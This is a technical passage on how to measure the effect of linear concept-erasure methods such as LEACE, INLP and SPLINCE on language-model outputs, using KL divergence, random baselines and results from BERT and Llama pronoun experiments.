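### An edit that passes both tests

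An edit can get a perfect result on both tests and still ruin the output. Let P be an eraser with no added constant that does well on both, and compare it with −P, which applies P and then reverses the sign of every coordinate.

The cosines are identical, because

(−Px)·(−Py) = (Px)·(Py)

and the lengths of the vectors are the same. The word-similarity score therefore agrees to the last decimal place. A new classifier can reverse the signs of its weights and make the same predictions from −Px as from Px. Its weights keep the same length, so the usual penalties on large weights make no difference either. Even the erasure is equally good. If PΣ = 0, then −PΣ = 0, and linear guardedness holds for both maps.

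The unembedding matrix can't reverse its signs to compensate for −P. If the vocabulary is only "he" and "she", and P leaves "he" with a logit 2 higher than "she", the probability of "he" is 0.88. With −P, the difference is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The KL divergence between the two outputs is (0.88 − 0.12) × 2, or 1.52 nats. In a larger vocabulary, −P reverses the ranking, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. Rescaling the hidden state before the unembedding matrix wouldn't repair this, because dividing a vector by its size doesn't change its sign.

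The example is artificial. INLP, R-LACE, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all use projections, and none of them would produce −P. Measuring how far erasure moves each vector would also reveal the problem, since −P sends any vector that P leaves unchanged to the opposite side of the origin. The example proves that passing both tests doesn't rule out such damage, but it isn't evidence of how often real erasers cause it.

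A less drastic edit, ½P, halves every vector after the erasure. It also passes both tests if the new classifier has no weight penalty. If nothing later rescales the vectors, the logit difference in the example shrinks from 2 to 1, and the probability of "he" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. An eraser that passes vectors through a neural network could plausibly change their lengths in this way.

### The same output with different cosines

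The converse also holds, since a model's cosines can change without any effect on its output. Park and colleagues consider multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of its transpose. The two changes cancel in every logit:

(Aw)·(A⁻ᵀh) = w·h.

Adding the same vector to every row also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits in a given context equally. As Park and colleagues point out, the training objective depends on these vectors only through the softmax probabilities. Training therefore doesn't determine which of the many equivalent versions of a model we get, and the cosines differ from version to version.

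This directly affects the word-similarity test. Suppose two models have the same output, but the second stores the first coordinate of each hidden state at ten times the size and the first coordinate of each unembedding row at a tenth of the size. An eraser deletes the second coordinate of each hidden state in both models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden states | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) |
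| Cosine before erasure | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cosine after erasure | 1 | 1 |

The deletion changes each next-token probability by the same amount in both models, but the cosine rises by 1 in the first and by only 0.02 in the second. So the size of a change in the cosines doesn't determine the size of the change in the output.

Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product w·v between unembedding vectors with wᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance of the unembedding rows over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying all rows by A also changes C, and the two changes cancel, so this measure doesn't depend on the version of the model. In Llama 2, most pairs of concepts that can vary independently were nearly perpendicular under this measure.

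Using this measure in a word-similarity test would remove one arbitrary element, but the test still wouldn't measure output damage, because the map −P would still pass. C also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, whereas the effect on the next-token distribution depends on which tokens are likely in the current context.

Models with nearly equal outputs can differ more in their representation geometry than models with identical outputs. Under suitable assumptions, two models with identical output distributions have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between their output distributions but highly dissimilar representations, related by a nonlinear transformation.

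These results compare whole models, in which the unembedding matrix can change along with the hidden states. An eraser changes only the hidden states, so a drop in the word-similarity score after erasure may still accompany damage to the output. The size of the drop doesn't indicate how much damage there is.

### Three erasers and two pronouns

Holstege and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of range affects the output of a real language model. They applied SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE to Llama models and examined the choice between "he" and "she" after prompts that mention a profession. Some professions, like "waitress", establish a person's gender, while others only suggest one through a stereotype. They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the factual gender.

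To separate the two influences, they fitted a regression of the form

ln(P("he") / P("she")) = β₀ + β_s · stereotype + β_f · fact.

Each observation is a prompt. The stereotype variable records which gender people associate with the profession, and the fact variable records the gender that the word itself establishes. The regression includes both because they are often correlated. The coefficient on the fact variable estimates how much the established gender affects the choice of pronoun when the stereotype stays the same.

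The table shows the factual-gender coefficient for Llama 2 7B. The values make sense as odds ratios, so 15.71 means that a one-unit increase in the fact variable multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 16. If 15.71 were added to the log-odds instead, it would multiply the odds by more than six million. The third column gives the change in logits, and the last shows how often "he" would be chosen over "she" after a one-unit increase from even odds.

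| Eraser | Factual-gender coefficient | Change in logits | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.71 | – | 94% |
| SAL | 5.90 | −0.98 | 86% |
| LEACE | 12.14 | −0.26 | 92% |
| SPLINCE | 24.27 | +0.43 | 96% |

The three erasers have the same kernel, so they are generally equivalent for a retrained linear classifier without regularisation. But they give quite different results when passed through the frozen unembedding matrix. When the edit comes directly before that matrix, its fixed vector b shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. The regression absorbs this shift into β₀, so differences between the other coefficients come from the range of the projection.

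The pattern resembles the two-dimensional waitress example. After SAL, the rows for "he" and "she" lose any signal they drew from the deleted directions. LEACE can restore some of that signal from correlated coordinates. SPLINCE restores more of it, because factual gender is the task it protects.

The best result depends on the purpose. LEACE stays closest to the original model. A user who mainly wants the model to follow the gender established in the text might prefer SPLINCE, but its higher coefficient means that the edited model reacts more strongly to factual gender than the original did. Its probabilities may therefore have moved farther from the original ones than they did with LEACE.

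The regression uses only the odds of "he" against "she", which don't determine the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.57, "she" 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.40. If an edit divides the probabilities of both pronouns by ten and scales up the others proportionally to a total of 0.94, the odds are still 19 to 1, so the regression result doesn't change. But the probability that the model continues with either pronoun has fallen from 0.60 to 0.06, and the KL divergence is 1.04 nats.

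### Does the smallest edit protect the output?

One argument for LEACE doesn't rely on either test. Among affine edits that achieve linear guardedness, it changes the vectors least in mean squared terms, so one might expect it to do the least harm to the output as well. In 2026, He and colleagues chose LEACE as their main eraser and described it in these terms, adding that it removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

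The theorem behind this defence covers more than ordinary squared distance. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that the same edit minimises the average of δᵀMδ for every fixed positive semidefinite matrix M. They also mention that M can serve as a local approximation to a measure such as KL divergence. If the output had the same sensitivity matrix in every context, LEACE would therefore minimise the half-variance approximation to the KL divergence without the user needing to know the matrix.

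A small movement at the last layer does limit the KL divergence. Let m be the largest absolute change in any logit. The average of e^(D_j) is at most e^m, and −D_i is at most m, so

ln(p_i/p′_i) = ln(Σ_j p_j e^(D_j)) − D_i ≤ 2m.

A logit can change by at most the length of its unembedding row times the length of δ, the change in the final hidden vector. If no logit changes by more than m, no token's log probability changes by more than 2m. The KL divergence is an average of these log-probability changes, so it can't exceed 2m either. For small m, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, gives a tighter limit of m²/2. The output must therefore be nearly unchanged if the vectors hardly move and the unembedding rows aren't too long.

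The limit is usually far too loose to be useful. If the longest row has length 1 and an edit moves a hidden state by 5, the limit is 10 nats. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so going from complete certainty about one token to equal probabilities for all of them lowers that token's log-probability by ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, which is only slightly more than the limit.

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case. It counts an equal shift of all logits as damage, although such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. It also assumes that the edit points along the longest row and that the affected token matters in the current context. In 4,096 dimensions, a random row of length 1 has a component of only about 1/64 in the direction of the edit, so moving the hidden state by 5 changes a typical logit by about 0.08, and the KL divergence is around 0.003 nats. In the dilution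 example, the hidden state also moved by 5, but the divergence was 1.81 nats, about 600 times as much.

The minimality theorem also has a gap, because it requires one fixed matrix M, whereas H changes with the probabilities. For example, with the four vectors used to introduce oblique projections, LEACE copies the first coordinate into the second, but a slightly different projection replaces the second with 0.8 times the first and erases the stereotype just as completely.

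| Second coordinate after the edit | Mean squared distance | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (SAL) | 2.00 | 0.164 |
| 0.8 × first coordinate | 1.04 | 0.090 |
| 1 × first coordinate (LEACE) | 1.00 | 0.094 |

The version with 0.8 moves the vectors farther than LEACE but changes the probabilities less. A logit change has a smaller effect at a probability of 0.88 than at 0.50, and squared distance doesn't reflect this. The difference between the two versions is tiny here, and LEACE is still much better than the orthogonal projection, so the example supports the defence as a rule of thumb. The defence is not a guarantee, because the difference could be larger in a real model.

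When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models, LEACE raised the loss less than SAL did in every model. But if a concept is strongly encoded, even the smallest edit that achieves guardedness has to move the vectors a long way.

The mean can also hide rare but severe changes. The mean squared change is 1 if every vector moves by 1, but also if 99% of vectors don't move and the remaining 1% move by 10. LEACE moves a vector in proportion to its component along the concept, so vectors with unusually large components move the most. In a gender erasure, these might come from passages full of gendered words, where next-token probabilities could change much more than the average suggests.

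### Edits in earlier layers

The discussion so far covers edits made directly before the unembedding matrix. The size of an earlier edit predicts the change in next-token probabilities even less reliably, because all the later layers process the changed vector.

A small edit δ at an earlier layer changes the final hidden state by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the edited one. The sensitivity matrix becomes JᵀHJ, as in *FishBack*. If two later layers each double the change, the logits move four times as much. The half-variance formula squares this factor, so a small KL divergence becomes about 16 times as large. Later layers can also shrink a change to almost nothing. Bounding the KL divergence would require a limit on how much the later layers can amplify any edit, and such worst-case limits tend to be much larger than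 the typical effect.

Larger edits can cross thresholds that derivatives don't predict. Suppose a later unit computes 10 × max(0, h − 1) from a coordinate h. Lowering h from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves its output at zero, but lowering h from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces the output from 2 to 0. Both edits have the same length, and neither test would distinguish them.

Even rescaling can spread the effect of a deletion to other coordinates. The hidden state (3, 4) has length 5. An orthogonal projection that deletes the second coordinate leaves (3, 0), and rescaling this to length 5 gives (5, 0). The first coordinate has grown by two thirds although the projection didn't change it, and any logit that depends on it changes too.

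In a transformer, later layers also combine information from different token positions. Editing the hidden state at one token can therefore change the predictions several tokens later. An eraser usually edits every position, so these effects can add up or partly cancel.

When a concept is erased from several layers, each edit changes the hidden states at all later layers, as Belrose and colleagues point out. An eraser fitted to a later layer of the original model may then not remove the concept completely, because its inputs now have a different distribution. Belrose and colleagues therefore work upwards from the first layer. They fit an eraser, apply it, and use the edited hidden states to compute those of the next layer, where they fit the next eraser. This keeps each eraser matched to its inputs on the fitting data, but each edit is minimal only for its own layer, and the theorem doesn't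 cover the edits' combined effect on the next-token distribution.

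## How to measure the change in next-token probabilities

The most direct way to measure an eraser's effect on a model's output is to run the model on the same text with and without the edit and compare the next-token distributions at every position. Both runs use the existing text as context, not tokens the model generates, so any difference comes from the edit. The comparison needs no labels or training.

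### Running the comparison

1. Choose documents that played no part in fitting the eraser. Include some where the erased concept should affect the next word and some where it should not.
2. Run the original model and keep the logits at every position.
3. Run the model again with the edit in place, at the same layer and positions as in actual use.
4. Compute the measures below at every position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random edits as baselines.
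6. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole documents.
7. Let both versions generate text freely and compare the results.

A useful check before step 3 is to run the code with an edit that does nothing, where P is the identity matrix and b is zero. The logits should be exactly the same in both runs. If they aren't, the runs differ in something other than the eraser, such as the number format of the hidden states. Code that subtracts the mean vector and adds it back may leave tiny rounding differences, which set a lower limit on the changes the test can detect. The logits will also match if the code never applies the edit. To rule this out, a second test can replace every hidden state at the layer with the same vector, which should ruin the predictions.

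The logits are a better basis for this check than the KL values. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, show that PyTorch's standard functions can return negative values, or non-zero values for identical distributions, because they add and subtract rounded numbers that almost cancel. With 32-bit numbers, the errors become serious only around 10⁻⁷ nats, which is too small to matter here, but with 16-bit numbers they can be serious around 0.001 nats. Setting negative results to zero hides the negative errors but doesn't correct the positive ones. Yang and colleagues instead compute the divergence from the differences between the logits, which gives exactly zero when the logits are equal.

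*QDA* (2026), a study of compressed models, reports that storing the full original distributions would take 0.21 to 0.56 terabytes for each of its sets of texts. It therefore keeps only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and merges the rest into one bucket. On nine models, this made the KL divergence at most 0.4% too low. The error equals the bucket's original probability times the divergence within the bucket, so it may be larger on texts where the next word is hard to predict. A simpler solution is to run both versions of the model on one batch of text at a time, compute the measures and discard the logits.

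### What to compute

Let p_t be the original distribution at position t, q_t the edited one and y_t the token that actually comes next. The KL divergence at that position is

KL_t = Σ_v p_t(v) ln(p_t(v) / q_t(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The loss measures how well the edited model predicts the text. For T tokens, it is

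L = −(1/T) Σ_t ln q_t(y_t).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the mean loss in nats per token. Bits per byte is T·L / (N ln 2), where T is the number of tokens in the text and N is its length in bytes. For example, a loss of 2.77 nats per token is a perplexity of about 16, or about 4 bits per token, which is 1 bit per byte if the average token is 4 bytes long. Perplexity depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, so bits per byte is better for comparing models with different tokenisers.

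A rise in loss is easier to interpret when converted into the amount of training compute that would give the same loss. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing hidden states in GPT-4 with approximations built from a small number of active features raised the loss to the level expected from 10% of the model's training compute.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both versions have the same most likely token:

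agreement = (1/T) Σ_t 1[argmax p_t = argmax q_t].

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rounding can distort this measure too. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that, with a common 16-bit format, the top two tokens had exactly equal logits at a median of 1.2% of positions. A tiny change can then reverse their order, so the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix should use 32-bit numbers.

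Total variation distance, used earlier to score frozen probes, is also useful here because it is easy to interpret. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one minus this distance as an "expected acceptance rate". A rate of 0.99 means that two models would pick the same token 99% of the time if their random sampling were coordinated to make them agree as often as possible.

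### What the loss hides

The loss uses only the probability of the token that actually occurs. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an edit changes them to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, before and after. The top token is also unchanged. But the KL divergence is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.04 nats.

The loss would have risen by 0.41 nats if the second token had come next, and fallen by 0.41 nats if the third had. The average change, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.3 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 0.41, which is again 0.04. In general, the KL divergence is the average rise in loss on tokens drawn from the original model. On text written by people, the loss may rise by less or even fall, because decreases on some tokens offset increases on others.

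Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, observed this cancellation in quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. On a set of Wikipedia articles, quantization raised the log probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others, and the changes were roughly symmetric around zero. Perplexity could therefore stay nearly the same while many individual predictions changed.

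Accuracy has the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The models were less confident in their wrong answers, so those changed more often than the right ones. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

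Suppose a model with these rates was originally right 60% of the time, and 40% of its changed wrong answers became right. Then 3.0% of all answers would go from right to wrong and 2.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, although 5.1% of answers had flipped.

### Averages and rare changes

Averaging the KL divergence over positions also hides whether a change is concentrated in a few places or spread evenly. If an edit produces a divergence of 2 nats at 10 of 1,000 positions and none at the rest, the mean is 0.02 nats. An edit that produces 0.02 nats at every position has the same mean. The second edit may be barely noticeable, but the first severely changes the model's predictions at 1% of positions.

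Sufficiently high percentiles distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the median and the 90th percentile are zero, the 99th falls right at the boundary between unaffected and affected tokens, and the 99.9th is 2 nats. It also helps to report the share of tokens above a fixed value such as 1 nat, which is 1% in this case, and to read the tokens that changed most, because ten large changes that all affect pronouns have a different explanation from ten scattered over a page of code.

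Felicio measures how unevenly the divergence is spread with the ratio

J = mean of √KL_t / √(mean of KL_t).

J is 1 if every token has the same divergence, and it falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. In the example with 10 affected tokens, J is 0.014/0.14, or 0.1. Across compressed models, Felicio found a median J of 0.38 on worked maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and 0.75 on ordinary text.

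This makes it risky to compare mean KL values from different kinds of text. Felicio compared pairs of compressed versions of the same model, measured on different collections of text. Among pairs whose shares of changed top tokens differed by at least 10%, the version with the lower KL had changed more top tokens in 8.1% of cases. With total variation, this happened in only 0.7%. It is therefore sensible to report both KL and total variation when testing an eraser on several kinds of text. Felicio's figures may not carry over exactly to erasure, because compression shifts logits roughly like random noise, while erasure pushes them in particular directions.

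### Change is not the same as damage

KL divergence measures how much the output has changed, but not whether the change is for the better. A successful eraser has to change the output wherever the model was using the concept, so the goal is not zero divergence, which an edit that does nothing would achieve.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance. Median KL, its 90th and 99th percentiles, perplexity and top-token agreement did no better.

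Their explanation separates the number of changed results from their direction. If a model's result changes on V of N questions, and a share f of those changes are improvements, its score changes by V(2f − 1)/N. Suppose 80 of 1,000 results change. If half are improvements, the score stays the same, but if only a quarter are, it falls by four percentage points. KL divergence mainly tracked V. In an extreme case from Felicio, two methods for removing weights from Gemma 3 4B both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lowered accuracy on maths problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

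For an eraser, one can judge the direction by separating texts where the output should change from those where it should not.

### Texts where the concept should not matter

If the erased concept is gender, suitable neutral texts include recipes, computer code and descriptions of chemical reactions. Any change in predictions on these texts is unintended, so the KL divergence should be close to zero, including in the upper percentiles.

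Research on editing facts in language models uses the same idea. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) measures the KL divergence on related prompts that the edit should not affect. Earlier scores compared only the probabilities of the original answer and the inserted one, so they could miss large changes to other words. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) also recommends comparing a model with its own earlier behaviour instead of with correct answers. This comparison suits neutral texts because most sentences have no single correct next word.

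How much divergence is acceptable depends on the application, but the divergence caused by compression gives a rough scale. In Felicio's experiments, rounding weights to 4 bits gave a median KL of about 0.11 nats, with values as high as 0.75. The near-original models in Nikolić and colleagues' study had a KL of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. These figures depend on the model and the text, so it is better to quantize the model under test and measure its KL on the same neutral texts. If an eraser changes the output more than 4-bit rounding does, its side effects are hard to call negligible.

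Some concepts, such as part of speech, matter in nearly every sentence and so leave no neutral text. One can at least break the results down by type of word. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used LEACE to erase grammatical information from BERT. Accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not change on verbs.

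### Texts where the concept should matter

The other set contains passages in which the original model uses the concept. If the output doesn't change on these passages, the erasure has failed in practice, even if a new linear classifier can't find the concept.

If the output does change, the next step is to check whether the right words changed. One can divide the vocabulary into concept words G, such as "he" and "she", and all other words R. The total divergence is then the exact sum of three parts:

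KL = KL(group totals) + p(G) · KL(within G) + p(R) · KL(within R).

The group totals for G and R come from adding the probabilities of the tokens in each group. The divergence within each group is calculated after rescaling that group's probabilities to add up to 1. As a made-up example, suppose the text so far is "The surgeon said" and the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.57, "she" 0.03, "that" 0.30 and "the" 0.10.

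| | "he" | "she" | "that" | "the" | KL from group totals | KL within pronouns | KL within other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.705 | 0.235 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Edit A removes only the preference for "he", as the user wanted. Edit B preserves the stereotype but makes the model avoid both pronouns. Edit C removes the stereotype but also reverses the order of two unrelated words. The total divergence alone would not show which type of change occurred.

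The tester should write down the desired result for each passage before running the comparison. If the aim is to remove only stereotypes, the odds of "he" against "she" should move towards even after "The surgeon said", but "she" should still be more likely after "The waitress said". Belrose and colleagues call for this kind of behavioural test on narrow concepts in *LEACE*, to check whether erasure changes a model as expected.

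### Random erasure

Deleting any directions from a hidden state can harm a model, whether or not they encode the concept. To account for this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared the eraser INLP with a control that deletes random directions. If the control changes the output as much as the eraser does, the comparison gives no evidence that the model was using the concept. The eraser should change the output more than the control on texts where the concept matters, and ideally do no more harm than the control on neutral texts.

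The random control has to delete as many directions as the eraser it is compared with. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased grammatical relations, such as subject and object, from BERT, which predicted 94.1% of words correctly before the edit. LEACE removed 41 directions, and deleting 41 random directions left accuracy at 93.7%. INLP applied 779 projections, and its random control reduced accuracy to 4.7%. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions will normally span the whole space, and the control probably deleted everything. If so, no eraser could do much worse, and doing better than this control proves very little.

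Results also vary with the random directions drawn. Belrose and colleagues reduced this variation by drawing new directions for each batch of text and averaging the results. If the eraser preserves the mean hidden state, as LEACE does, the control should preserve it too. Otherwise the control shifts every vector by a fixed amount, which makes the eraser look less damaging than it is.

### Random displacement of the same size

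For an eraser that removes only a few directions, random erasure is a weak baseline because it barely moves the vectors. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64, deleting k random directions removes k/4,096 of its squared length on average, so the vector moves by about √k, or 1 when k = 1. The same hidden state may have a component of 5 along a direction chosen by LEACE, and deleting that direction with an orthogonal projection then moves the vector by 5. Since the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, the larger movement alone could produce 25 times the divergence.

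A second baseline corrects for this by moving the original hidden state at each position in a random direction, by the same distance that the eraser moves it. If the eraser changes the output more than the random move does, the size of the movement can't explain the difference.

The effect of moving a hidden state in a random direction depends on how that direction is chosen. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved hidden states in the middle of a small GPT-2 model and measured the KL divergence on about two million tokens. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space had less effect than those that followed the natural variation of the hidden states. A fairer baseline is therefore the difference between two hidden states from unrelated passages, scaled to the required length. Lee and Heimersheim also found that differences between artificial vectors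 with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states had a similar effect.

They found that directions that subtract the original hidden state have a particularly strong effect. Unlike a random displacement, a projection subtracts part of that state, so random displacement may be too lenient a baseline for an eraser. Random erasure also subtracts part of the state, which is a good reason to run both baselines. The invented results below, on neutral text, show how to read them together.

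| KL, eraser | KL, random erasure | KL, random displacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 | Deleting that many directions is harmful whichever they are |
| 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.030 | The eraser moves the vectors too far |
| 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.002 | The deleted directions also carry something the model needs on neutral text |

INLP often deletes hundreds of directions, so random erasure is usually the more informative baseline. Matching the size of the movement matters more for LEACE because it deletes few directions.

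### Confidence intervals over documents

Tokens from the same document are not independent. If an eraser disrupts a model's handling of recipes, it will affect many tokens in each recipe, so a formula that treats every token as a separate observation will make the result look too precise.

Suppose the sample has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the KL values of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of only 0.05. The variance of the mean is then about 51 times (1 + 999 × 0.05) what it would be if the tokens were independent. The 100,000 tokens provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the true standard error is about seven times the one calculated by assuming independence.

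The paired bootstrap described for word pairs avoids this error if it resamples whole documents. For each sample, it divides the total divergence by the number of tokens and compares an eraser with a baseline on the same documents. Felicio applies the same principle to larger units, treating 54 combinations of model and text collection as independent instead of the 802 compressed versions tested on them.

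Confidence intervals for very high percentiles need more data. If only two documents contain tokens above the 99.9th percentile, the bootstrap gives little information about how common such tokens are. Adding documents will help more than using longer ones.

### Letting the model write

All these measurements use a fixed text, but in normal use the model reads its own output, so one changed word can lead to others. If two models agree on the top token at 99% of positions and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on 100 tokens in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 tokens it is below 1%. The actual chances may be higher because, as Felicio found, disagreements tend to cluster.

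The divergence also adds up over a passage. For text sampled from the original model, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole passages is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. A mean of 0.02 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 500 tokens, which makes the edited model about 22,000 times less likely than the original to write the same passage, taking the geometric mean over passages.

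A free-generation test gives both versions of the model the same prompts. If both always choose the most likely token, one can record the position where their outputs first differ. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes this position as a measure of compression damage, on the grounds that perplexity misses small changes at an early stage. After the first difference, the models have different contexts, so a word-by-word comparison of their outputs reveals little about quality. To judge quality, someone has to read the texts, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

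Dutta and colleagues read Llama 2 70B's outputs in this way and found that the 4-bit version often did not follow instructions and made more mistakes than the original, although its accuracy on MMLU was within 1% of the original's. They acknowledge that their reading was subjective. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, which gave some of the smaller compressed models higher scores than the originals. They attribute this to noise in the judging.

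### Texts and information outside the test

The sample should cover the main uses of the model, because a low divergence on recipes and chemistry doesn't show that the model can still write code or answer in Portuguese. An eraser fitted on short biographies may change the model's hidden states on computer code in ways that wouldn't show up in tests on biographies. Results should be reported separately for each kind of text, since an overall average can hide a failure on a kind that makes up little of the sample.

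The divergence does not identify which information the edit removed. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats could mean that the model has lost information about plurals, or that all its predictions have become less certain. Sorting the affected tokens by type can suggest an explanation, and a classifier trained on the edited vectors can test it.

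## What direct measurements have found

Few studies have measured a language model's outputs after erasure, and they mostly report accuracy or loss instead of a full KL divergence. None of the results below includes a SimLex score, but some include a classifier's accuracy or a cosine for the same edit, so we can check whether those measures agree with the output measurements.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

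Elazar and colleagues devised amnesic probing to find out whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. They used INLP to erase a grammatical property from one layer, then let the rest of the model predict words from the edited vectors. A fall in accuracy could mean that BERT needed the property, or that INLP had destroyed something else. To distinguish these explanations, they used random erasure and a selectivity control, in which they attached the correct label of the erased property to each edited vector. If INLP removed only the property, accuracy should recover.

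The table shows the original results, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reprint alongside their own. BERT's accuracy before the edit was 94.1% because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Erased property | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, random | KL, INLP | KL, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 7.63 | 4.61 |
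| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 3.21 | 0.36 |

INLP harmed BERT far more than the control edit did for both part-of-speech properties. For grammatical relations, INLP and the control both ruined the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether BERT uses those relations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection computes the difference between each class's mean vector and the mean of all the other classes, then removes the directions of these differences with a single orthogonal projection.

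| Edit | Relations: accuracy | KL | Fine part of speech: accuracy | KL | Coarse part of speech: accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 7.97 | 14.6% | 6.08 | 73.0% | 1.99 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.7% | 8.98 | 4.9% | 8.90 | 90.2% | 0.47 |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 0.89 | 65.4% | 1.63 | 86.9% | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 0.34 | 71.0% | 1.06 | 90.2% | 0.19 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.7% | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.00 |

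INLP now did less harm than its random control in two of the three cases, which reverses the original result for fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP gives no evidence of a causal link in these cases. But the control for grammatical relations was too harsh because it probably deleted everything. INLP's 779 projections lowered the rank of the test vectors (the number of independent directions they span) from 739 to 110, so a fairer control would delete 629 random directions.

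LEACE and mean projection did much more harm than their controls, so the particular directions they deleted clearly mattered to BERT's performance. Part of the gap may still be due to how far the vectors moved, because neither experiment included a control that moved them the same distance in a random direction. All the new results come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say their repeat runs gave similar results.

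Mean projection and LEACE both delete the directions in which the class means differ, so if fitted to the same data they have the same kernel and differ only in their ranges. Word-prediction accuracy was 3.3 to 7.3 points higher after LEACE than after mean projection, and the KL divergence was 35% to 62% lower. The choice of range therefore affected BERT's output, as it did for Llama's pronouns after profession words.

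### How much of the loss was damage?

If BERT uses information about parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information should lower its accuracy. Sorting the errors by type of word helps separate this expected effect from damage. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE reduced accuracy by 60 points on conjunctions and 50 on pronouns, as well as causing the large drop on determiners reported earlier. Accuracy on nouns rose by about one point. It seems plausible that BERT relies on grammar for function words and on meaning for nouns.

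INLP also reduced accuracy by 16 points on nouns, 22 on prepositions and 44 on particles, while LEACE did not reduce accuracy on any of the three. Since both methods targeted the same property, these extra losses look like damage. However, the samples appear to be tiny, as the percentages are consistent with as few as 34 determiners and five conjunctions, so the exact sizes of the drops deserve little confidence.

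In a more realistic setting, where the word to predict is hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57.0% before the edit. Erasing fine-grained part of speech lowered it to 37.6% with LEACE, 34.2% with mean projection and 13.9% with INLP. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two properties.

The selectivity control should also separate damage from the expected effect. Its weakness is that an output layer can use the attached labels only after being trained to do so, which makes this control a kind of retrained classifier.

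| Erased property | Edit | Accuracy with BERT's output layer | Accuracy with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | INLP | 8.7% | 87.1% |
| Relations | Mean projection | 79.5% | 96.8% |
| Relations | LEACE | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 14.6% | 92.2% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 65.4% | 96.8% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 71.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 73.0% | 96.6% |
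| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 86.9% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 90.2% | 96.8% |

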